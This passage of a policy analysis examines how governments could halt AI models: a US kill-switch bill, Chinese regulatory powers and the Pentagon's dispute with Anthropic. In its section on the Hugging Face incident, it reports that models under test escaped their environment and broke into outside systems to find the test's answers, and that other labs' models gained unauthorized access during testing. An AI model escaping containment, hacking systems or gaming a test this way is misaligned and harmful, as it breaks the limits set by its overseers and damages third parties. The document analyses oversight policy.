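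A lab would answer that all four actions concern models in use, and it could quote Lieu in support. That reading seems stronger. Under either reading, the department could act only after an incident had happened outside testing, so it could not stop a training run because of what the finished model might do.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, could hack. OpenAI (2026) says it had weakened their safeguards for the test and was running them in an environment without direct internet access. The models escaped that environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, to look for the test's answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release.

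Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated July 16, reported unauthorized access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with public models. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on July 19. The next day, the company connected its models to the break-in, and it said so publicly on July 21.

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days later and cited the incident as a reason for it. But Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just before Hugging Face breach AI kill switch bill was introduced* (2026) points out that the posted draft is dated July 13, before either company had disclosed the incident. The timing may explain why the bill fits the incident so poorly. Fox News' *AI kill switch bill could shut down rogue models* concludes that the break-in would "probably not" have triggered the emergency power, because it arose during structured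 testing.

The department would have had some arguments that the exemption didn't apply. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. OpenAI also found that its models had begun evading their restrictions during training runs in May, and training isn't obviously a test. But the bill leaves "other structured testing" undefined, which gives a lab wide latitude to claim the exemption.

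An order would have added little anyway. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on the day of its alert, and it later restricted access to the research model and delayed some of its training. Cutting off customers would have had no effect because the model had no customers.

The exemption would also exclude other incidents. *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, from the Institute for Law & AI, lists four cases in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during testing, and three companies that Google's Gemini hacked in the same way. The FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill on audits and incident reporting, has a broader definition. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay by a self-described non-lawyer, reads it as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment.

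### Whether a cloud reseller is covered

A company can be a covered entity without building a model. Amazon and the other cloud companies that resell Anthropic's models appear to meet the requirement to operate the technology and offer it to third parties. The revenue test uses gross revenue, so it would probably count everything customers pay, including any share the reseller passes on to Anthropic. If the total reached $500 million in a year, the secretary could order the reseller directly to stop serving the model after an incident. This power would matter most if the lab refused to withdraw the model.

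The order would apply to Amazon as a seller of the model, but it would not clearly apply to Amazon's business of renting Anthropic the machines it trains on. A company that only rents machines to labs probably falls outside the definition.

The list of actions doesn't mention training, chips or electricity. The bill does include "compute allocation" in a list of milder measures that CISA must consider when it writes the rules on shutdown capability. There it means a lab giving its own model less computing power, not a supplier cutting off the lab.

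### Proposals that reach data centers or training

A shutdown power proposed in 2026 as an amendment to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would apply to data center operators. An operator can switch off machines without the lab's help, which stops both training and inference but may also stop other customers' work. An order would not bind data centers abroad, so a foreign lab could keep serving British users from there. TechRound, a British technology news site, reported in May that the government had not approved the amendment. One expert it quoted thought shutdown powers should be a last resort, because by the time a system has to be switched off entirely, people have already missed the warning signs.

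Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on training in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), proposing legislation that would let the US government block risky training at frontier labs. Labs would also face mandatory risk assessments and outside testing, and might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

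This would still be an order to the lab, but the government could issue it before anything had gone wrong. Amodei also wants evaluators inside the labs, who could tell a training run from a large inference job more easily than an inspector outside the building. David Sacks, who had defended the June order, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that benefit the companies they are supposed to restrain.

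### Who would control the switch

Some critics of H.R. 9917 worry about who would use it. The Next Web notes that the power would go to an administration that has spent the year in a dispute with Anthropic and could use it as a political weapon. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful AI Models?* says that a shutdown power invites abuse if it is too concentrated and fails when needed if it is too diffuse.

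Lieu replies that the government has already shown it will shut models down without such a law. In June it had to improvise with a trade rule that had no defined thresholds and no milder options. He compares the bill to agencies' existing powers to recall food, toys and cars. The bill would constrain the secretary more than export law constrained Commerce. It requires a specified kind of incident, a proportionate response and a report to Congress, and it gives the company a route to court. But it sets no standard of evidence, and the official who issued the order would also decide the first appeal while the model stayed offline.

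The bill requires only that an order be proportionate, so a secretary could order a full shutdown as the first step if the incident seemed serious enough. Lieu describes the power more narrowly, as "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do". Fox News raises the question of how a shutdown would affect hospitals and other users that depend on a model. CISA would have to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when it wrote the rules, but the bill doesn't expressly repeat that duty for emergency orders.

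The CyberScoop opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* argues that a mandatory off switch is a built-in weakness for attackers to exploit. The Clipper Chip was an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with guaranteed access for the government. Researchers found a serious flaw in it the following year. The piece also argues that foreign governments will avoid American AI if Washington can turn it off.

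The comparison is weak in one respect, because the Clipper Chip gave the government access, while H.R. 9917 would leave the controls with the company. Labs that serve models from their own cloud accounts can already switch them off, as Anthropic did in June, and so could an attacker who took over those controls. The bill might still add risk if labs had to build new mechanisms to comply, particularly for models embedded in other companies' products. Supporters see more danger in having no requirement. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes a statement by Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, that no law guarantees that the companies can shut down their most powerful models.

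### Prospects in December 2026

At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, before the newly elected members take their seats in January. If Congress doesn't, the bill lapses and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

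Lieu would then have more influence over the agenda. House Democrats, who take control of the chamber in January, elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post, on November 18. He is drafting a separate bill on the testing, auditing and disclosure of AI models.

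## How Chinese authorities give orders to AI companies and their hosts

Chinese officials already have much of the power that H.R. 9917 would create in the United States. They can suspend an AI service, close an app or revoke a company's license. They can also get a company to stop doing something without issuing a formal order, which is probably how the country's chatbots were made to stop reading exam papers for a few days in June 2025 and again in June 2026.

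### Who can give the order

The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). It also serves as the office of a Communist Party commission chaired by Xi Jinping, so its requests carry more weight than an ordinary ministry's. A company must pass a security assessment and register with the CAC before it offers the public a chatbot that could influence opinion.

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the CAC issued in July 2023, govern these services. Six other regulators signed them, including the Education Ministry, according to the Library of Congress' notice *China* (2023). PwC's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) explains that the draft provided for fines and termination of the service, but the regulators removed both. Under Article 21 of the final version,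 they suspend a service if the company refuses to correct a problem or the violation is serious.

Article 2 matters more for a halt to training because it exempts companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A lab that trains a model and keeps it in-house is therefore outside these rules, however capable the model is.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology licenses the hosts. A company needs a telecommunications permit from the ministry or one of its provincial branches to legally rent out server space or cloud computing. A lab that trains on its own machines isn't renting anything out, so the permit gives officials less leverage over it.

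The State Council, China's cabinet, can restrict network communications in a region. Before it had a specific law for this, the government cut most of Xinjiang off from the internet for about ten months after the July 2009 riots. A cut like that would stop a lab from serving users elsewhere, but it might not stop a training run, because the chips mostly communicate with each other inside one site.

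The Emergency Response Law, whose revised version took effect in November 2024, allows the government in charge of responding to an accident to restrict the use of equipment and suspend business activities that might make the harm worse. After a public security incident, the government can also take control of the electricity supply in a specified area. Any of these measures could stop training, but officials would first have to classify what had happened as an emergency. The law was written for floods, factory explosions, epidemics and riots, and a model that might become dangerous next year doesn't fit easily into any of those categories.

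### What the Cybersecurity Law allows

Officials get most of their everyday power over online companies from the Cybersecurity Law. The legislature amended it in October 2025, and the new version took effect on January 1, 2026. The articles below follow the translation by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, titled *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026).

| Article | What it allows or requires | When it applies |
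|---|---|---|
| 29 | Nobody may give technical support to people who endanger cybersecurity | The supporter knows what they are doing |
| 50 | App stores and transmission services must stop serving a user | They know the user is spreading malicious programs or banned information |
| 58 | Officials summon the head of a company, which must then take the measures they require | A network poses "relatively significant security risks", or an incident has occurred |
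| 60 | Authorities restrict network communications in specified regions | The State Council approves it, for national security, public order or a major incident |
| 69 | Regulators suspend a business, close its website or app, or revoke its license | The company refuses to deal with banned information, or the case is serious |

Article 58 comes closest to a general power to stop an AI company. The law defines a network as any system of computers that collects, stores, transmits, exchanges or processes information, which would cover a training cluster. Officials at the provincial level or above can use the article without showing that anyone has been harmed or that the company has broken a rule. H.R. 9917, by contrast, would require an incident outside testing.

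On paper, the article is weak because none of the law's penalty clauses mentions it. The law lets officials suspend a business or revoke its license mainly for other offenses, especially publishing information that the state has banned. A company that neglects its basic security duties faces only a fine of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million). So if a lab ignored a summons over a risky training run, officials would have to find a different violation to punish.

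This gap probably matters less in China than it would in the United States. Large companies there very rarely fight a central regulator in court, and a regulator who looks for another violation is likely to find one.

The 2025 amendments also added Article 20, which commits the state to support research on algorithms and the construction of computing power, and to strengthen "risk monitoring and assessment as well as security supervision" of AI. The article does not give authorities the power to halt any activity.

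### The chatbots and the university entrance exam

About 13.4 million Chinese students took the gaokao, the national exam that largely decides who gets a university place, between June 7 and 10, 2025. During the exam, the country's main chatbots stopped helping with photographed questions. *Alibaba, Tencent freeze AI tools during high-stakes China exam* (Ding, 2025) reports that Tencent and Moonshot turned off photo recognition in their chatbots, Yuanbao and Kimi, during exam hours. Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao still accepted pictures but refused a photo of a test paper. Asked why, Yuanbao and Kimi cited the fairness of the exam.

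The restrictions varied a good deal between companies. According to City News Service's *AI Platforms to Restrict Exam Assistance Features During Gaokao* (2026), Doubao could still identify a landscape, while Kimi rejected every image. If officials asked for the restrictions, they seem to have specified the result and left the method to each company.

The companies did the same in 2026. At 8:30 am on June 7, Southern Metropolis Daily reporters outside a Shenzhen exam site sent Doubao a picture of a mock exam paper. On an iPhone, Doubao replied that the function was closed and would reopen after each session, while on a Huawei phone it rejected the picture as non-compliant (Wu and Huo, 2026, *高考期间禁用AI拍题答疑？*). After the exam had begun, the reporters tried the same picture on Yuanbao, Qwen and DeepSeek, and all three declined to help.

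### Who asked for it

No published order is known for either year. In early June 2026, the Education Ministry announced a campaign against exam fraud together with the cyberspace and police authorities. Legal Daily's *AI押题”等虚假宣传滋生 舆论呼吁监管部门强化涉考网络治理* (2026) summarized the campaign's priorities, which included phones in the exam room, cheating devices, stand-in candidates and false information online, but not chatbot functions. The nearest thing to an official statement came on June 6, when the police promised to prevent people from using AI models to help candidates cheat, according to a Guangdong radio station's *高考期间，公安机关将全力防范AI大模型被用于助考等违法犯罪行为* (2026).

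State media credited the companies with the gaokao switch-off. *AI can assist preparation for taking 'gaokao' exams* (Shan, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, said that several platforms had announced or indicated "corresponding adjustments" but named no agency behind them. Xing Yanru's commentary on a state news site, *高考AI“限时静音”背后* (2026), called the switch-off technical self-discipline.

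The companies' earlier statements to a reporter suggest the opposite. On May 26, the newspaper Red Star News asked several of them about their plans, and City News Service relayed the answers. A Doubao customer service representative already expected the service to suspend photo-based problem-solving but said official notices had not yet arrived. Baidu's business division said it had not yet received any directive. A representative of iFlytek, another AI company, had seen no concrete instructions either but thought all the major models would probably have some limits.

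Three days later, the state broadcaster CCTV reported that every major platform it had contacted said it would stay open during the exam but place special controls on exam-related functions at set hours (Asia Business Daily, *AI Also Pauses*, 2026). The Education Ministry, the CAC, the police and other agencies had already met by video on April 21 to plan exam security and promised to crack down on high-tech cheating (Zou, *Education ministry calls for safe, fair college entrance examination*, 2026).

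People who say that a notice hasn't arrived yet usually expect one. Officials probably asked for the restrictions, at least in 2026, and the companies probably knew from the year before what the request would be. But the companies could also have acted on their own. None of them would have wanted to be the one whose chatbot helped a student cheat, and they had little to lose from the restriction.

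In December 2021, the Education Ministry announced that it was suspending its review of homework-answer apps and that apps already registered would lose their registration. Zuoyebang, one of the largest, lost its registration but stayed in the app stores, and the company told TechNode (2021) that people could keep using it while it reapplied.

The exam case is good evidence that China's AI companies can all switch off a function across the country at a set time and switch it back on a few hours later. It is much weaker evidence about a halt, because the companies turned off only one feature for part of the day on a few days, and everything else kept running, including any training. A student with an open-weight model on a laptop could also have photographed a practice paper and had it solved at any hour.

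### How informal instruction works

Chinese authorities usually give companies informal instructions by phone or in private meetings. This is called "window guidance", a term from banking, where China's central bank would privately tell commercial banks how much to lend. Regulators in many other industries now work in a similar way.

Officials announce some of these meetings. The "interviews" in Article 58 are the legal form of a practice called *yuetan*, in which officials summon the head of a company, explain what is wrong and expect it to be fixed. In the best-known example, four financial regulators summoned Jack Ma, the founder of the payments company Ant Group, and two other executives on November 2, 2020. The next day, the Shanghai stock exchange suspended Ant's share sale, which would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was due to start. The exchange cited the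 meeting as one of its reasons.

Companies comply because they will need approvals from the same officials later. An AI company has to register its public models with the CAC, and its cloud business depends on a permit from the industry ministry. If it refused a request, its next registration might take months longer than expected, and officials would not have to explain the delay. The company would also struggle to challenge an order in court if it was never written down.

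This makes the method very fast. Officials don't need to draft a rule, record findings or wait for comments. The US Commerce Department moved almost as quickly against Anthropic in June 2026, but it had to put its demand in a letter and name the law it was using, and critics began to find fault with the letter within days.

Outsiders have to infer informal instructions from what companies do, as with the reported instructions to Chinese companies about buying Nvidia chips. Anyone with a phone could check whether Doubao would read an exam paper, but it is hard to tell from outside a data center whether a training run has stopped. If Beijing told another government that it had privately instructed its labs to stop training, that government would need inspectors on site or have to trust the claim.

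It can also be unclear when an instruction ends. The exam restrictions would obviously end when the exam did, but an instruction to go slowly on some kind of model would have no clear end date. A cautious company might keep following it long after officials had lost interest.

### Didi and the app stores

Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company, went public in New York on June 30, 2021. According to press reports, the CAC had suggested that Didi postpone the listing until it had reviewed its own data security, but Didi went ahead. The government responded quickly, through formal and public action.

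On July 2, the CAC opened a cybersecurity review and barred Didi from registering new users. On July 4, it said the Didi app had illegally collected personal information and, citing the Cybersecurity Law, ordered app stores to remove it. The app disappeared from the main Chinese stores, including Apple's, within about a day. On July 9, the CAC ordered the stores to remove 25 more of the company's apps and told websites and other platforms not to let users access or download them.

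While the order was in force, people who already had the app could still book rides, and drivers could still accept them. But Didi couldn't gain new customers, which gave its rivals a long time to attract them.

Lifting the measure took far longer than imposing it. Didi withdrew its shares from the New York exchange in June 2022. In July, the CAC fined the company 8.03 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, and fined its chairman and its president 1 million yuan each. The company's fine was hundreds of times the maximum in the Cybersecurity Law because the CAC also relied on newer data protection laws, under which it can fine a company up to 5% of its annual revenue. Didi resumed registering users on January 16, 2023, and its app returned to the stores over the following days, about 18 months after its removal.

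The same order would have even less effect on an AI company. Removing DeepSeek from the app stores would block new downloads, but people could still use it through its website, installed copies of the app and other companies' products. A chatbot runs on machines that belong to the lab or its cloud provider, so officials would have to order one of them to shut it down.

The case is still evidence of how intermediaries behave. Apple, a foreign company, obeyed as quickly as the Chinese app stores, and none of the stores is known to have asked a court to review the order. Didi's experience also helps explain why so few companies ignore a suggestion from the CAC.

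### Stopping training, or cutting off a tenant

Beijing is not publicly known to have used any of these powers to stop a training run, though officials could have stopped a project by informal instruction without anyone outside the company finding out. The 2023 measures don't cover a model that the public can't use. Article 58 probably does, and the Emergency Response Law might in a crisis, but both readings are untested.

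Apart from the exam restrictions, the best-known move against an AI company in 2026 concerned ownership. In January, the Commerce Ministry said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent company founded in China that later moved to Singapore, complied with Chinese rules on exporting technology. The ministry worried about losing the technology and did not object to its development.

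If China's leadership decided to halt AI training, it would need to contact fairly few people, because regulators know which companies have enough chips for training. The politics would be harder, because the state is paying for more AI computing and Article 20 now commits it to doing so.

Chinese authorities could probably make a cloud company drop a lab, though no such order to a Chinese cloud provider is publicly known. Article 29 would apply if the host knew that its tenant was breaking into other people's networks, and Article 50 covers malicious programs and banned content. Neither fits a lab training a model lawfully. Article 58 is more promising, because the cloud company is itself a network operator. Officials could tell its chief executive that one tenant's work makes the network a security risk and require the company to remove that risk.

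Since 2005, China has required websites to register with the industry ministry and barred hosting companies from connecting any that haven't. The government could extend this rule to AI by forbidding cloud providers to run any model not registered with the Cyberspace Administration of China. To cover training too, it would need a new registration for models under development, because the current process starts when a company wants to offer a service to the public.

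This route would work best on labs that rent, such as Moonshot, and would add little against Alibaba, which owns its cloud.

### Where Beijing's orders might not reach

Local governments have invested in AI companies. In March 2025, state-owned investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put money into Zhipu, a Beijing lab. Cities also compete for data centers and for the jobs and prestige that a successful AI company brings. Article 9 of the Cybersecurity Law gives local departments part of the enforcement work, so some of the officials checking on a halt could work for a government that has invested in the company. They might warn the company before an inspection or accept a weak excuse. The central government can overrule them when it cares enough, as it did in its 2021 campaign against cryptocurrency mining.

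Article 79 leaves the protection of military networks to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, so a CAC order would not bind an army laboratory. Networks that handle state secrets come under additional secrecy rules, and outsiders would have little chance of confirming that work on them had stopped. The 2023 measures also exempt state-backed institutes that never offer their models to the public. A halt that bound only commercial labs could therefore leave the government's own projects running, which some officials might prefer.

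The Cybersecurity Law applies to networks in mainland China, wording that CSET's translator notes leaves out Hong Kong and Macao as well as foreign countries. Beijing would have to rely on its power over the parent companies to enforce a halt at the sites in Singapore and Malaysia that Alibaba and ByteDance have used. That power is strong, but compliance would be harder to check because Chinese inspectors have no right to enter a Malaysian data center.

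Beijing could stop its labs from publishing new weights with a few phone calls. It could also have existing models removed from Chinese download sites such as ModelScope, which Alibaba runs. It could not remove copies already downloaded elsewhere.

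## The Pentagon's attempt to make contractors cut ties with Anthropic

On February 27, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent cloud computing to both the Pentagon and Anthropic. If these three companies had obeyed, Anthropic would have lost most of its compute.

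A federal judge blocked the ban 27 days later, and government lawyers eventually conceded that no statute authorized it. Hegseth wanted different contract terms, not a halt to Anthropic's research. But no other publicly known US government action has come as close to cutting a frontier lab off from its suppliers.

### A dispute over two uses of Claude

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In fall 2025, the Pentagon asked the company to drop all its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its two restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

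On February 24, Hegseth gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, until 5 pm on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon's partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

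The two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other implied that it was essential to national security. Hegseth did not carry out the second threat, which would have had the opposite effect to a halt.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. In a social media post at 3:47 pm the next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth posted his announcement on X a little over an hour later.

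### What each measure reached

Under Hegseth's post, a military contractor could neither buy Claude nor sell anything to Anthropic, even if the deal had no connection to military work. Read literally, the ban applied to Amazon's cloud contracts with Anthropic and probably to its investment in the company. Nvidia, whose chips Anthropic uses, also had military business to protect. So does SpaceX, which now rents data centers to Anthropic.

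The post made each supplier choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon, but it didn't order anyone to disconnect a machine. A supplier that valued Anthropic more could in principle have given up its military contracts.

Hegseth signed two formal measures on March 3, and both were much narrower than his post. One was a designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a law on the security of sensitive military systems. The other was an exclusion under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Press coverage often calls the post and both measures "the supply chain risk designation", although they differ greatly.

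| Measure | Dealings it reached | Dealings it left alone | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's announcement, February 27 | All commerce between Anthropic and any military contractor, supplier or partner, including sales of compute to Anthropic | Trade with companies that have no military business | Blocked since March; ruled unlawful in August |
| Designation under § 3252, March 3 | Anthropic's work as a contractor or subcontractor on national security systems, such as those for intelligence, command or weapons | Contractors' commercial use of Claude; sales to Anthropic | Blocked since March; ruled unlawful in August |
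| Exclusion under § 4713, March 3 | Pentagon contracts with Anthropic, and subcontracts that use it to perform work for the Pentagon | Contractors' work for other customers; sales to Anthropic | Upheld in September; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

Government lawyers described some of these limits in court. They said contractors could keep using Claude for work outside the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* (2026). Under § 3252, a contractor could even use an ordinary Claude license to write software for a military system, as long as Anthropic wasn't a formal subcontractor on the project.

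Both statutes concern what the government buys, directly or through its contractors. They can stop Anthropic from selling to the Pentagon, but a government couldn't use them to cut off a lab's training, because they don't let it block Amazon from selling computing to Anthropic. Only the announcement covered what the lab itself buys, and no statute authorized it.

### What agencies, customers and cloud companies did

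Federal agencies obeyed the president within hours. That Friday, the General Services Administration, which buys technology for much of the government, suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. State Department staff received instructions to cancel everything with Anthropic as soon as possible.

The Pentagon itself moved more slowly because it depended on Claude. Hegseth required Anthropic to keep serving it for up to six months, and a memorandum in early March gave the Pentagon 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

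According to evidence that the government didn't rebut, Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on a Pentagon system. So if the government ordered a lab to stop serving its models, officials would have to turn off the government's own copies separately.

Anthropic's customers were the first private companies to react, and more than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns about the measures. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its non-military work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that if the measures took full effect, it would lose 50% to 100% of its defense-related revenue and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue.

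No large cloud company is known to have stopped supplying Anthropic. Lin's order describes the harm to Anthropic in detail, including nervous investors and customers, but mentions no supplier that left. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were still selling Claude in June, when the export order on Fable 5 interrupted the sale of two models.

The suppliers had good reasons to wait. Soon after the post, Just Security's *What Hegseth's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation of Anthropic Does and Doesn't Mean* noted that there was no sign the Pentagon had put the designation into effect. Within a week Anthropic had the formal letters, which didn't repeat the ban on all commerce. Amazon and Google would also have damaged their own investments in Anthropic by dropping it. It is hard to know whether the suppliers would have held out for months if the Pentagon had been punishing contractors.

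Four technology trade groups supported Anthropic in court with TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026). In the California case, groups representing government contractors described terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and said there was no clear guidance on what the rules required.

Even a narrow measure can make companies withdraw further than the law requires. After the Pentagon won its case on the 2018 law in September, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. For a contractor with a small Claude subscription and a large military business, eliminating them may be cheaper than proving that no Claude output ends up in a project where it isn't allowed.

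### The California ruling

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. It challenged the announcement, Trump's instruction and the § 3252 designation before Lin in San Francisco. It had to challenge the exclusion separately in the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, because Congress gave that court exclusive power to review actions under the 2018 law.

On March 26, Lin issued a preliminary injunction against all three measures before her. She thought Anthropic would probably show that the government had punished it for its speech, denied it a fair process and exceeded its authority under the statute. The injunction didn't require the Pentagon to buy Claude, and it could still change suppliers by lawful means. On April 3, the General Services Administration announced that it was restoring Anthropic's products.

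The government appealed but did not seek an emergency stay. Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on August 27.

By then the government had stopped defending the ban on contractors. Its lawyers argued that the post had no legal effect, because Hegseth could not have meant to issue an order he had no power to issue. Lin replied that Hegseth had declared it final and effective immediately. The Pentagon could also have enforced it without any formal step, by refusing new contracts to companies that kept dealing with Anthropic. Hegseth never withdrew the post, and in March his lawyers had declined to agree to an injunction against it.

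Lin also found the designation unlawful. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. Lawfare traces the provision to an incident in which a foreign intelligence service infected classified networks through a USB drive. Anthropic had not behaved like a saboteur. It had stated its terms openly and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

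The government's evidence was also thin. Its entire rationale was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, although Pentagon rules assign the risk assessment to a different official. Michael completed the memorandum one business day after Hegseth announced the result. In it, he warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, a claim that the government later dropped.

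The statute also requires the secretary to determine that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Hegseth wrote that none was, but Lin found no sign that anyone had considered one.

Lin concluded that the government wanted to make an example of a critic. Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "rhetoric" in his post, and Michael cited the company's conduct in the press as a reason for the higher risk in his memorandum. Yet the day after the designation, Michael told Amodei by email that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April, the White House was discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new Mythos model.

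Anthropic lost one claim, which relied on the *Youngstown* steel case to argue that Trump had no power to tell agencies to stop using its products. Lin held that the company hadn't shown that the president clearly exceeded his constitutional authority, but she still blocked the agencies from carrying out the instruction because it was retaliatory. A president therefore has a stronger position when telling agencies to stop using a model than when telling private companies to stop supplying its developer.

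### The D.C. Circuit ruling

On April 8, Judges Karen Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 law while the case continued. They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but they gave more weight to the Pentagon's control over its technology during an active military conflict than to one company's finances. They did not decide whether the exclusion was legal. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the Pentagon had canceled its contracts with Anthropic and barred contractors from using it as a subcontractor.

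On September 25 the same judges upheld the exclusion two to one. Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). At a hearing in May, both had questioned whether the court could legally second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

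The outcome depended heavily on the wording of the 2018 law, which defines supply chain risk as the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to disrupt or deny its use. Katsas read "manipulate" to mean skillfully control, which doesn't require a bad motive. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these had stopped the model from doing tasks that government users requested. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in a military operation overseas. The majority thought this gave the Pentagon ample reason to doubt that Claude would work when needed.

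Katsas considered the same events as Lin but reached the opposite conclusion on free speech. Anthropic had argued publicly for limits on AI for years, yet the Pentagon awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Negotiations continued after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January 2026. The Pentagon acted only when Anthropic rejected the contract term. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes Katsas's view that heated rhetoric "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging whether a government action is lawful.

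Henderson dissented, reading the statute's list of verbs as describing deliberate subversion by deception. She thought the statute settled the case, so she did not address the free speech question. She warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon finds unreasonable counts as a risk. CCIA, an industry group that had supported Anthropic, raises the same concern in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

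The statutes use different definitions, so the two courts could reach different results under them without conflict, but they contradicted each other about motive. The September decision did not revive the ban on contractors. The government was never prepared to defend that ban before the D.C. Circuit as a measure under the 2018 law.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse expects the full court to rehear it, because the court has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

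### Limits on pressure through third parties

American officials often try to influence a company by talking to its banks, insurers or suppliers. The Supreme Court set a limit on this in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* in 2024. After a school shooting in 2018, Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, had urged insurers and banks to reconsider their ties with the NRA, a gun rights group. The NRA alleged that she also privately offered to overlook unrelated violations by the insurer Lloyd's if it stopped doing business with gun groups.

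The justices held unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment. An official may criticize a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but may not coerce them into punishing it for its views. This rule also applies when the official acts through a business relationship. Lin cited *Vullo* on this point when the government argued that the dispute with Anthropic was only about a contract.

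Hegseth announced the ban publicly and attacked Anthropic's opinions in the same post, which was less subtle than what the NRA alleged. A private call to Amazon's chief executive threatening the company's military contracts because of what Anthropic had said would have been just as unlawful, but harder to prove. Chinese officials face no comparable constraint in practice when they give informal instructions.

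*Vullo* wouldn't prevent Congress from requiring cloud companies to stop supplying large training runs. The case concerns coercion aimed at speech, and the Court left Vullo free to enforce insurance law against real violations. A lab could still challenge even a neutral law by arguing that training or serving a model is speech, a question neither Anthropic ruling settles.

### Whether the government can act before a hearing

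The Fifth Amendment generally requires the government to give a company notice and a chance to respond before taking away a legal right. Anthropic learned of the ban from social media. In its brief to the appeals court, Anthropic (2026) says it received the formal determination under the 2018 law on March 19, more than two weeks after Hegseth signed it.

Lin held that this came too late. The government had publicly labeled Anthropic a security risk and taken away its right to compete for federal work, which together entitled the company to a hearing first. An emergency can justify acting before the hearing, for example when a suspected terrorist group might move its money. Lin saw no such urgency here, because the Pentagon tests each new Claude model and decides when to install it. A chance to respond would also have let Anthropic correct the mistaken belief that it could shut Claude down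 remotely.

The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that the Pentagon could hear Anthropic's objections after excluding it. The 2018 law lets an agency delay notice when it finds an urgent national security interest, and the Pentagon had told Anthropic of the exclusion promptly and then let it object.

A government that wanted to stop a dangerous training run could make a stronger case for urgency, especially if advance notice would give the lab time to copy the weights elsewhere. It would also need evidence about that particular run. Its claim of an emergency would look weak if the same order let the government keep using the lab's models for six months.

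### A halt based on safety findings

Lin's ruling could still allow similar action by a government with a better record. She distinguished the Anthropic case from a 2026 case in which another appeals court had upheld a Trump order affecting federal unions. That order contained no retaliatory language and had a legitimate national security basis, so a few hostile remarks in an accompanying document didn't invalidate it.

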